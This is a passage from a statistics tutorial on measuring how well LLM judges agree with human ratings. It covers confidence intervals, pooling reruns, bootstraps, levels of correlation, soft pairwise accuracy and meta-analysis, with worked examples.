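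Arawjo's warning also applies to the SummEval part of the study. Its evaluation set had 320 summaries of only 20 articles, so its intervals are probably too narrow. The interval for the increase in alpha would still exclude zero if it were considerably wider.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A result can be non-significant because there is no difference or because there are too few data to detect one. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* compared only five models and found rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 between human and automatic scores, neither of them significant. With five points and no ties, a rank correlation is significant only if the two orders match perfectly or are exact opposites, so a moderately good judge could not have produced a significant result. The approximate interval around 0.67 is very wide, from −0.6 to 0.98.

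A narrow range of scores can have the same effect. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the judge's scores for how actionable the decisions were did not correlate significantly with the managers' scores. The paper attributes this to nearly all the scores being close to the maximum. With so little variation and only ten decisions, the test could not distinguish a good judge from a useless one.

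To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers choose the largest difference they would ignore, then check whether the interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. The usual equivalence test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, so it uses a 90% interval. Han and Kim's rewritten rubric changed the judges' Kendall correlation with the SummEval experts by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. That interval would support equivalence with a margin of 0.05, but not with a margin of 0.02. Han and Kim ran no equivalence test and say their result should not be taken as evidence of no change.

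If judges A and B have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the interval for the difference of 0.10 between their correlations with the human labels runs from approximately −0.08 to 0.28, so B could be slightly better than A or much worse.

### Testing against a useful minimum

The same reasoning applies to a single judge. A developer who would use a judge only if its true correlation were above 0.50 should test it against 0.50. With Fisher's transformation, the test is

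z = [transformed r − transformed minimum] × √(n − 3)

For judge A, with an r of 0.60 on 100 items, this gives (0.693 − 0.549) × √97 = 1.42, for a one-sided p-value of 0.08. Testing the same r against zero gives a p-value far below 0.001. So the developer can be almost certain that the judge's scores are related to people's, but not that the judge is good enough.

*Judge's Verdict* required judges to have an r of at least 0.80 with people. It applied this threshold to the observed r, which can be above 0.80 even when the true r is not. With its 1,994 answers this matters little, since an observed r of 0.813 would be enough to show that the true r is above 0.80 if the answers were independent. With 100 items a judge would need 0.85, and with 40 items 0.88.

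The intended use should determine the minimum correlation, but the quality of the human labels limits how high the correlation can be. If the labels were one SummEval expert's ratings of coherence, the ceiling would be 0.748, so even a perfect judge would be expected to fall short of a minimum of 0.80.

The number of items needed for an 80% chance of a significant result depends on the comparison. If the true correlation is 0.70, a test against zero needs about 14 independent items, but a one-sided test against 0.60 needs about 207. Detecting a true difference between correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 takes about 210 items if the two judges have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and about 660 if it is 0.3.

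Researchers rarely make these calculations before collecting labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that studies often use a convenience sample of expert ratings and typically give no reason for its size. A pilot with a few dozen items can provide rough estimates of the correlations and of how similar items in the same cluster are. If the items are clustered, adding new articles usually increases power more than adding more summaries of the same articles.

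## Error bars when the judge has been run several times

Suppose a judge scores the same 100 items three times, and its correlations with the human labels are 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. Their standard deviation is 0.01, so a report might print "r = 0.54 ± 0.01". But Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.67 for a correlation of 0.54 on 100 items, or roughly ±0.14.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different uncertainties. The ±0.01 is how much the correlation changes when the judge scores the same 100 items again, while the interval shows how much it could change with another 100 items of the same kind. Someone who plans to use the judge on new items needs the interval, and a reader who mistakes ±0.01 for that interval will greatly overestimate the precision.

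Three runs give a poor estimate of the rerun noise. If the runs' correlations vary normally, an observed standard deviation of 0.01 is compatible with a true one from 0.005 to 0.063. For the rerun noise of an average score, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends an estimate based on the scores of individual items. The analyst computes each item's variance between runs, averages these variances and divides by the number of items. In a simulation with 100 items, five runs and scores set by coin tosses, the usual estimate from the five run averages had about 500 times the variance of this one.

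Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculated both kinds of interval for 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Automatic tests marked the programs, so the variation between runs came from the models being tested, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems on average.

| Target of the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 | Width in percentage points |
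|---|---|
| Success rate on these 99 problems, over further runs | 4.1 |
| Success rate on new problems of the same kind | 18.2 |
| Neither: all 495 attempts treated as independent | 8.6 |

The last interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the first purpose and about half as wide as it should be for the second. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

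"Run" can also mean that the system under test wrote new answers, and a "±" from judge reruns alone leaves out the variation this causes. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), new answers from the tested models caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance in the benchmark score as rerunning the judges on the same answers. The scores came from a panel of three judges, which probably reduced the variance from the judges.

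### Stacking runs as if they were new items

A correlation of 0.15 on 100 items has a p-value of 0.14. If an analyst puts five runs of the judge into one table with 500 rows and the correlation is still 0.15, software reports a p-value of 0.0008. Two runs would be enough to produce a "significant" p-value of 0.03. However many runs are added, the table still contains only 100 items and 100 human scores.

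The formula for clustered items converts the rows into an equivalent number of independent items. Because an item's human score is the same in every row, the only correlation that matters is q, the correlation between runs. If q is 0.8, the 500 rows are equivalent to 500 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 119 independent items. A test that treats all 500 rows as independent would find a significant correlation about 34% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, for a judge whose scores were unrelated to people's.

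*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to tests of whether a compressed language model has become less accurate. The paper's tests use only the questions that one version answers correctly and the other doesn't. Suppose there are ten such questions and the original model answers seven of them correctly, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. If five reruns gave identical answers, stacking them would turn this into 35 out of 50 and a p-value of 0.003. More identical reruns could make the p-value arbitrarily small without adding any information.

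Their remedy is to average the runs so that each item has one score, then do a single test, which for two models is a paired permutation test. In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues ran an open OpenAI model 24 times on each question. Repeating the evaluation unchanged shifted accuracy by 0.5 percentage points (p = 0.76). Limiting the length of the model's context reduced accuracy by 7.0 points (p = 0.00001), so the test can still detect real differences after averaging.

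The same remedy works for a correlation. In the example with 100 items, averaging five runs with a q of 0.8 would raise the correlation from 0.15 to about 0.16 and lower the p-value from 0.14 to 0.10. The reruns add about as much evidence as 19 more items would.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls the stacking error pseudoreplication, the term used in experimental science. An alternative to averaging is a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between items and between runs together. Lin notes that the two approaches are equivalent when every item has the same number of runs and the aim is to summarise items. In that case, averaging is simpler.

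Votes from different judges cause the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges choose between a better and a worse answer. The judges were five open models, each used with two prompt styles. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from a set of 250 and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better answers. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant preference in 79% of these samples, compared with 52% for a test with one observation per pair.

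The additional significant results were not false, since one answer in each pair was better according to the dataset's labels. But the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the variance of the average vote about 2.85 times what the pooled test assumed. If the two sets of answers had been equally good, a test that understated the variance this much would still have found a significant difference about 25% of the time. Pooling doesn't always change the conclusion. On mathematics and on following precise instructions, the two tests gave different results in at most 2% of samples. Pooling reruns of one judge is riskier than pooling different judges, because reruns usually resemble each other more.

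### Combining the runs' p-values

Some analysts test each run separately and average the p-values. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, but *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) points out that an average of valid p-values can fall below it more often.

An artificial case shows why. Suppose the second run's p-value is 0.10 minus the first's whenever the first's is below 0.10, and equal to the first's otherwise. Each p-value is valid alone, but their average is exactly 0.05 whenever the first is below 0.10, which happens 10% of the time. Doubling the average corrects for the worst possible relation between the runs, as *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) explains. The table applies this and other rules to runs with p-values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.

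| Rule | Result | Valid for runs on the same items? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.040 | Not guaranteed |
| Twice the mean | 0.080 | Yes |
| Smallest value times three (Bonferroni) | 0.090 | Yes |
| Geometric mean times 2.718 | 0.106 | Yes |
| Fisher's method | 0.003 | No |

Fisher's method, a standard way to pool separate experiments, combines p-values by adding their logarithms. It assumes the p-values are independent, as *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes. Applying it to three judge runs on the same items treats them as three separate experiments, which is the same mistake as stacking.

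Reruns of one judge are unlikely to be related in the way the artificial case requires, and the plain mean of their p-values will usually be too conservative. If the runs' test statistics are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the mean of many one-sided p-values falls below 0.05 only about 2% of the time under the null hypothesis. The mean therefore tends to miss real effects, and it still doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. A single test on the averaged scores avoids both problems.

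Reporting the best run produces too many false positives. With five runs and a q of 0.8, there is about a 13% chance that at least one run is significant when the true correlation is zero. Rerunning the judge until a run is significant, with a limit of five runs, gives the same false positive rate, because it finds one whenever any of the five would have been significant. If the analyst stacks the runs and tests after each one, almost any correlation will become significant with enough runs. Lin advises researchers to fix the stopping rule and the list of tests to correct for before collecting any data.

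### A bootstrap for items and runs

Zhou and colleagues describe a two-stage bootstrap that resamples items and then runs. Adapted to the correlation between a judge and people, it has four steps:

1. Draw as many items as there are in the sample, with replacement, keeping each item's human score. If the items are clustered, draw whole clusters.
2. For each drawn item, draw as many run scores as it has, again with replacement, and average them.
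3. Correlate these averages with the human scores.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the correlations.

The procedure counts some run noise twice, because the original averages already contain it and step 2 adds more. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of average success rates, this widened the intervals by at most 4.8%. The two-stage intervals contained the true value 94.9% to 95.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% to 94.8% when resampling items alone, without step 2, and 60% to 72% when treating every attempt as independent.

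The extra noise also lowers a correlation. With three runs, step 2 would lower a correlation of 0.55 to about 0.54 if q is 0.8, and to about 0.51 if q is 0.5, and the whole interval would shift with it. For a noisy judge it is therefore better to skip step 2 and resample items with their averaged scores. This still covers both uncertainties, because each item's averaged score already includes run noise.

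To get an interval for a judge that will score each item only once, the analyst instead draws items with all their runs, computes one correlation per run, and records the mean of those correlations. To find out how much a rerun on the same items would change the result, the analyst can keep the items fixed and apply only step 2. With three runs, the resulting interval will be about 18% too narrow, because so few runs understate the variation.

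### Splitting the variance

A bootstrap over items can give an interval about new items from a single run, but measuring how much of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs requires repeated runs. Anand used three runs per item for this reason.

The split is easiest to see in the judge's average score. In the invented table of six summaries at the start, the judge's three runs matched on four summaries. Of the other two, one scored 2, 1 and 3, and the other scored 3, 4 and 2.

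- **Run part:** The variance between runs is 1 for two summaries and 0 for four, so the average is 0.33.
- **Item part:** The variance of the six averaged scores is 1.90. Of this, 0.33 ÷ 3 = 0.11 is remaining run noise, which leaves 1.79.

The variance of the judge's overall average is then

(item part + run part ÷ runs per item) ÷ number of items

If we ignore that the summaries share articles, the standard error is 0.59 with one run, 0.56 with three and 0.55 with an unlimited number. Twelve similar summaries with one run each would give 0.42 and take 12 judge calls, compared with 18 for the three runs. Zhu and colleagues note more generally that once the items are chosen, more judge calls don't change the item term.

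Repeating runs can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + (run part ÷ item part), which is 1.19 here. For the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. On about 80% of problems, a model passed or failed all five runs, which left little run noise to remove. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and the factor would probably be larger at a higher one.

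Wang finds that run noise usually exceeds item noise, which seems to contradict this conclusion. But Wang measured the difference between two models on the same questions, mostly at higher temperatures. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so much of the item variance cancels in the difference, while the two models' run noise adds up. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 percentage points with one run and no pairing by question. It falls to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and many runs averaged. Extra runs will therefore probably help more when comparing two judges, or two systems, on shared items than when estimating one judge's average.

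### More items or more runs

When new items cost nothing, one run per item is best for a fixed number of judge calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that part of the noise in judge calls depends only on the total number of calls. Spreading the calls over more items leaves that part unchanged and reduces the variance that comes from differences between items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used a pilot study to decide whether to add questions, prompts or runs.

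In a validation study, however, each new item also needs human labels. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for this case:

best number of runs = √[ (run part ÷ item part) × (cost of a new item ÷ cost of a run) ]

For a test of a correlation against zero, q replaces the item part and 1 − q replaces the run part. If q is 0.8, the labels for an item cost $5 and a judge call costs 5 cents, the best number of runs is √(0.25 × 100) = 5. The table shows what a $1,000 budget would buy.

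| Runs per item | Items | Equivalent number of items with one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 3 | 194 | 224 |
| 5 | 190 | 226 |
| 20 | 166 | 205 |
| 50 | 133 | 165 |

Three runs are nearly as good as five, so a rough estimate of q is enough. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per item, then spending most of the remaining money on more items.

A developer who acts on individual scores, for instance by sending low-scoring replies to a reviewer, needs to limit the error on each one. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) tries to minimise the largest error on any single item by running the judge more often on items whose scores vary more. An item whose scores have a variance of 1 needs four times as many runs as one with a variance of 0.25 to reach the same precision.

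All these intervals apply to one judge with one prompt. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and differences in how they rated particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Run noise accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight runs of each combination would cut it by about 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

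A small pilot can check the effect of the prompt's wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent each item to a judge twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. Across 25 judges and four tasks, changing the wording altered more verdicts than repeating the same wording did, most of all for coherence ratings from 1 to 5. They did not interpret the difference for judges whose repeated verdicts under the same wording matched on less than 90% of items, because such a judge can seem unaffected by a new wording when its agreement is already too low to fall much further.

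## Combining results across systems and datasets

Most validation studies cover several systems, criteria or datasets, so the analyst has to combine many scores into a few figures. The method of combining them can change the sign of the correlation. In the invented table of six summaries, the correlation between the averaged scores was 0.79 over all six, −0.5 within each article and −1 over the three systems.

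### Three levels of correlation

Deutsch and colleagues arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each source text. An analyst can compute three correlations from this grid. SummEval, with 16 systems and 100 articles, shows how many points each one uses.

| Level | Calculation | Points in SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Put all outputs in one list and compute one correlation | 1,600 |
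| Within source | Compute a correlation over the outputs for each source text, then average these correlations | 16 in each of 100 correlations |
| System | Average each system's scores over all source texts, then correlate the averages | 16 |

Correctly scoring every summary of a confusing article as poor raises a judge's item-level correlation. The within-source correlation excludes this effect, so it suits a judge that will pick the best of several answers to one question. The system-level correlation suits a judge that will rank systems.

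Papers don't use these names consistently. Deutsch and colleagues call the within-source correlation "summary-level", but they note that other researchers have used that name for a correlation over all summaries at once. Readers therefore need the formula, or at least the number of data points, to tell which correlation a paper reports.

### Why system averages usually agree better

Suppose that consistent differences between systems account for 20% of the variance in both the human scores and the judge's scores, and that differences between outputs of the same system account for the other 80%. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9 on the between-system part and 0.3 on the within-system part, the item-level correlation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

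Averaging 100 outputs per system leaves the system part unchanged and divides the rest by 100, from 0.8 to 0.008. The system-level correlation is then

(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.008 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 + 0.008) = 0.88

Averaging has removed most of what the judge was bad at without improving the judge. The 20% share is realistic, since Narayanan found that systems account for 18% to 34% of the variance in the SummEval experts' scores.

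Averaging can also lower the correlation. If the judge favours certain systems, so that its correlation on the system part is only 0.2, the item-level correlation is 0.28 and the system-level correlation is 0.20.

In the summarisation data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, the word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 correlated with the SummEval experts' labels at about 0.6 at system level and 0.3 within articles. The system-level figure is much less certain because it is based on only 16 systems. For the related metric ROUGE-2, the 95% interval for Kendall's tau was −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval and 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008, an older dataset with 58 systems. Deutsch and colleagues' resampling tests suggested that more of the uncertainty came from the choice of systems than from the choice of articles, so labelling more summaries by the same 16 systems would reduce it only to a limited extent.

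### Judges and people on 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports correlations both over single replies and over each model's average. People and a panel of three judge models rated 300 replies from 25 language models on five traits. Over single replies, the correlation between human and panel ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, meaning caution and a tendency to refuse. When the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models, the correlations for these two traits were 0.38 and 0.78.

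The judges had also rated all 2,500 replies in the study, which gives a second set of correlations over the 25 models.

| Trait | Judges' averages from the same 300 replies | Judges' averages from all 2,500 replies | 95% interval for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.84 |
| Responsiveness | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.06 to 0.86 |
| Boldness | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
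| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.82 |
| Deference | 0.38 | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.59 |

Both columns use the same human averages, which rest on about 12 replies per model. If one model's 12 replies were by chance unusually cautious, both the people and the judges scoring those replies would have rated that model as more guarded. This shared sampling error raises the figures in the first column but mostly disappears from the second, where each judge average covers about 100 replies. The second column is therefore better evidence that the judges can describe a model's general behaviour. The 300 replies had also been selected to cover a wide range of judge scores, which may have raised the figures in the first column further.

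The intervals are wide even with 25 models, which is more than most studies have. The models are also not fully independent, because three of the 17 developers contributed three or four models each.

A simple feature that varies between systems can also produce a system-level correlation. The judges' average verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the models' average word counts, and people's ratings correlated at 0.44 with them. A program that only counted words would therefore have correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings, which is not clearly worse than the judges' 0.53.

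### Soft pairwise accuracy

A developer choosing between two systems mainly needs to know which one is better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the judge and human raters put in the same order. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. The WMT translation competition adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021, partly because a few outlying systems strongly influenced Pearson's r.

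*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* identifies two weaknesses in pairwise accuracy. It gives a pair of systems that people could barely tell apart the same weight as a pair with an obvious difference. It also takes few distinct values, since 14 systems form only 91 pairs. In the 2022 English-to-German data, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct accuracy values among them, and five metrics tied at one of those values.

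The paper's alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how confident the people and the judge are about each pair. For systems A and B, the analyst computes a one-sided p-value from the people's scores and another from the judge's. Each is the share of random reshufflings of the scores between the two systems that give A at least as large a lead as the observed one. A value near 0 means that A is clearly ahead, a value near 1 means that B is, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate them. Then

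soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |people's p − judge's p|)

| People's p | Judge's p | Credit in pairwise accuracy | Credit in soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the second and third rows, people clearly prefer A and the judge is nearly undecided. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives full credit in one row and none in the other, although the judge's scores hardly differ between them. The soft version gives both similar partial credit. In the last row, the judge loses credit for being certain about a pair that people found nearly equal.

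Across six WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023, the number of statistically significant differences between metrics was on average 31% higher with soft pairwise accuracy than with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The soft version's ranking of the metrics also changed less when the researchers left out some translation systems. WMT made soft pairwise accuracy its official system-level measure for 2024.

Soft accuracy can give a useless judge a high score when the systems are very similar. A judge that gives all systems the same average has a p-value of about 0.5 for every pair, so it gets half credit on pairs that people are sure about and nearly full credit on pairs that they can't separate. A judge that is less noisy than the human labels also loses credit when it detects a real difference that those labels are too noisy to show. Soft accuracies from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare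 because more items push p-values towards 0 or 1.

### Pooling can create or reverse a correlation

The simplest way to combine results from several datasets is to put all the items in one list. In the invented example below, the datasets in the first pair differ greatly in quality, and those in the second pair differ in how generously the judge scores them.

| Dataset | People's scores | Judge's scores | r in the dataset | r for the pair pooled |
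|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 | |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | −0.20 |
| D | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | |

The judge can't rank the items within A or within B, but both the judge and the people score everything in B higher than everything in A, so pooling the two datasets gives a correlation of 0.90. In C and D, the judge ranks the items perfectly within each dataset, but its scores are two points too high in one and two points too low in the other, so the pooled correlation is negative.

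Statisticians call a reversal like the one in C and D Simpson's paradox. Both pooled figures are calculated correctly, but a developer could rely on the 0.90 only to tell the items in A from those in B, not to rank the items within A. To pool the items without either effect, the analyst can first subtract each dataset's average from its scores, separately for the people and the judge. The pooled correlation is then 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D.

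Pooling criteria has the same effect on yes-or-no verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with two criteria. The easy one is met in 80% of items, and the judge has a kappa of 0.9 on it. The hard one is met in 5% of items, and the judge has a kappa of 0.2 on it. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the two kappas, which is 0.55. Micro-averaging puts all the verdicts in one table and computes a single kappa, which they estimate at about 0.85.

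The micro-averaged kappa is so high mainly because the criteria differ in how often they are met. Suppose a judge ignored the items and answered at random, saying "met" 80% of the time on the first criterion and 5% on the second. Its expected kappa would be 0 on each criterion but 0.58 on the pooled verdicts, because it would correctly say "met" far more often on the first criterion than on the second.

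Rao and Callison-Burch also describe a third option, which is to combine each item's verdicts into one (for example, an item passes if it meets every criterion) and measure agreement on the combined verdicts. They recommend reporting all three figures when a rubric has more than a few criteria. If a developer will act on the combined verdict, its kappa is the most relevant of the three, but it doesn't show which criterion needs a better prompt.

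Large benchmarks often have far more than two criteria. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) had experts rate Russian-language answers from seven language models on 66 criteria, about 16 of which applied to a typical answer. They report the automatic judges' errors for each criterion but break down the correlations only by model and by task. These correlations therefore appear to mix criteria, so a judge could raise them by learning which criteria usually get high scores.

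### What an average of correlations hides

Averaging per-dataset correlations avoids the problems of pooling, but it hides how much a judge's performance varies between datasets. A judge with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets has the same mean, 0.6, as a judge with a correlation of 0.6 on each. A developer who knew which task was coming would choose the first judge for tasks like those in the first two datasets and the second judge for tasks like those in the third.

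Martynov and colleagues published a separate Spearman correlation for each of the seven models whose answers their judges scored. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlations range from 0.616 to 0.771, with a reported average of 0.674. Two judges can also rank differently on average than on a single model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 has a higher average correlation than the 32-billion-parameter judge the researchers trained (0.647 compared with 0.627), but the trained judge has the higher correlation on answers from Llama 3.1 405B (0.613 compared with 0.591).

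Even the term "average" is ambiguous. The plain mean of GPT-4o's seven correlations is 0.678, and for M-Prometheus, a weak judge, it is 0.006 instead of the reported 0.019. The reported averages may be weighted by each model's number of answers or calculated from all the answers pooled. The differences are small here, but the examples above show that they can be larger.

Deutsch and colleagues remark that correlations are not additive, so strictly they can't be averaged, though this is standard practice in summarisation research. A common alternative is to convert each r with Fisher's transformation, average the results and convert the mean back. For correlations of 0.2 and 0.9, this gives 0.68, while the plain mean is 0.55.

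Fisher's method is reasonable if all the datasets have the same true correlation and their measured correlations differ only by chance. If the true correlations differ, the plain mean is usually easier to interpret, because it estimates the correlation to expect on a dataset picked at random from the collection. Fisher's method also gives more weight to very high values. It raises the erratic judge's average from 0.60 to 0.75 and leaves the steady judge's at 0.60, although few developers would call the erratic judge better.

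### Choosing the weights

Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.8 on 1,600 items, 0.5 on 200 and 0.2 on another 200.

| Weights | Average |
|---|---|
| Equal for each dataset | 0.50 |
| Proportional to the number of items | 0.71 |
| Proportional to precision, on Fisher's scale | 0.74 |

Equal weights treat each dataset as one example of a kind of task. Size-based weights let the largest dataset dominate, and a dataset is often large only because its labels were cheap to collect. Precision, which is 1 divided by the sampling variance, equals the number of independent items minus 3 on Fisher's scale. The last two rows therefore use nearly the same weights and differ mostly because of the transformation.

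If the 1,600 items are clustered and carry only as much information as 470 independent ones, as SummEval's might, the precision-weighted average falls to 0.65. Precision weights give the most accurate estimate when all the results share one true correlation. These results clearly don't, because the samples are too large for chance to explain a gap between 0.8 and 0.2.

### Coefficients that do not measure the same thing

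The correlations in an average may also measure different things. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* averages ten Pearson and three Spearman correlations, which range from 0.40 to 0.94, and reports a mean of 0.68. The highest, 0.938, is for one of the five dimensions of a safety rubric for psychological support. Another, 0.92, is for scoring how well clinical questions gather information, while one of the lowest, 0.483, covers five subjective dimensions of counselling replies.

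The judges also differ, ranging from GPT-4 to a model with four billion parameters trained for the task. The mean of 0.68 therefore doesn't describe any particular judge or task. The pattern in the values is more useful, since open-ended counselling is mostly at the low end, and scoring clinical skills and summaries against a set rubric is mostly at the high end. But the 13 studies differ in so many ways that this is only a hint about which tasks suit judges.

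The choice of reference labels can matter as much as the task. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on 51%. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts and 0.24 after the researchers altered them. Someone averaging results across studies could use either figure from each.

The correlation r changes with the range of quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size, and noisy labels limit how high it can go. In the study of 25 models, for example, verbosity ranks fourth of the five traits by the judges' correlation with people, at 0.53. But the people's average verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, compared with 0.62 for guardedness. Correcting for noise in the people's averages would give about 0.95 for verbosity and 0.80 for guardedness, which reverses their order. These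 corrected values are rough because the reliabilities are estimates from 25 models, but they suggest that the difference between the raw correlations comes mostly from noise in the human labels.

The choice of items has a similar effect. Deutsch and colleagues compared SummEval, whose articles were drawn at random, with another set of summaries from the same news collection. The second set's creators had picked summaries across the range of automatic scores, so it included more that were clearly good or clearly bad. The metrics mostly had higher correlations on this set, with narrower intervals.

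A shared set of items can solve part of this problem in advance. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested language models on two tasks in 30 languages. For the grammar task, linguists wrote sentences in each language, and the researchers kept the 100 that were hardest for a group of models. They warn that the scores are comparable only within a language, because nothing ensures that the Finnish sentences are as hard as the Khmer ones.

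The other task has the models translate the same 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, after which three judges compare the results with the originals. The scores can be compared across languages because the source sentences are the same. On 300 of these translations, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators. Burkert and colleagues also report this correlation separately for languages with much, moderate and little training data. This is sensible because translations into rarer languages tend to be worse, and that difference alone could raise the pooled correlation.

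### Undefined and missing results

The correlation between a judge's scores and human labels is undefined when all the values in either set are the same. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.6 on each of four datasets and gives every item in a fifth the same score. Its average correlation is 0.60 if the analyst drops the fifth dataset and 0.48 if the analyst counts it as zero. Some common data-analysis software skips undefined values without a warning, so a judge that gives every item in a dataset the same score can get a higher average than one whose scores on that dataset correlate weakly with the human labels.

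How to handle constant scores depends on whether they come from the judge or from people. If the judge gives every item the same score while people see differences, its scores contain no information about the order, and counting the correlation as zero is fair. If people gave every item the same label, the dataset can't be used to test whether the judge orders items correctly, and counting the correlation as zero would penalize the judge for a property of the items. The analyst should then leave the dataset out of the average, say so, and report the judge's absolute error on it.

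Burkert and colleagues follow the common convention of setting the Matthews coefficient (the same as phi) to zero when it is undefined. This is fair in their grammar task because exactly half of the sentences in each language contain an error, so the correct labels always vary and the coefficient is undefined only when a model gives the same answer every time. The convention would be less fair in a safety evaluation where some datasets contain no harmful replies.

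Whole datasets may also be missing for some systems or judges. Martynov and colleagues gave nine of their 35 task types, mostly questions about data and programming problems, to only three of the seven models. One of the three was GPT-4o, which the experts scored highly on these tasks. Its overall average in their table is 1.479 out of 2, compared with 1.542 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not given these tasks. On the 26 task types that both models were given, GPT-4o's plain average is 1.436, so it trails by 0.11 rather than 0.06.

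Averages over judges need the same check. If one judge refused to score a difficult dataset, a fair comparison uses only the datasets that every judge scored, and the refusal should be reported separately.

Missing results are harder to see in a review of published studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies, but its mean correlation comes from 13 of them. If researchers were less likely to report low correlations, or to publish when their judge had failed, the mean would be too high.

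### Random-effects meta-analysis

Random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine trials, can also combine correlations from different datasets. It assumes that each dataset has its own true correlation and that the datasets come from a wider population. It then estimates how much the true correlations vary between datasets, separating this variation from sampling noise.

Suppose a judge has correlations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four datasets of 100 independent items each. The calculation has four steps.

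1. Fisher's transformation turns the correlations into 0.203, 0.424, 0.693 and 1.099. Their mean is 0.604, which converts back to a correlation of 0.54.
2. The variance of the four transformed values is 0.149. Sampling noise alone would produce a variance of 1 ÷ 97 = 0.010, so an estimated 0.138 comes from real differences between datasets. This quantity is called τ² (tau squared, unrelated to Kendall's tau), and its square root is 0.37.
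3. I-squared is the share of the variance that sampling noise can't explain, 0.138 ÷ 0.149, or about 93%.
4. The squared standard error of the mean is 0.149 ÷ 4 = 0.037. The 95% prediction interval, the range where a new dataset's true correlation should fall, is 0.604 ± 3.18 × √(0.138 + 0.037). The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. After conversion, the interval runs from −0.62 to 0.96.

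Another common version of the formula uses 2 degrees of freedom and gives −0.83 to 0.98. Either way, the mean of 0.54 is almost useless for predicting how the judge would do on a fifth dataset.

An analyst who assumed one true correlation would draw a very different conclusion from the same data. The mean would be 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.61, which contains only one of the four observed correlations. That interval looks precise because the analyst has treated the 400 items as samples from one population.

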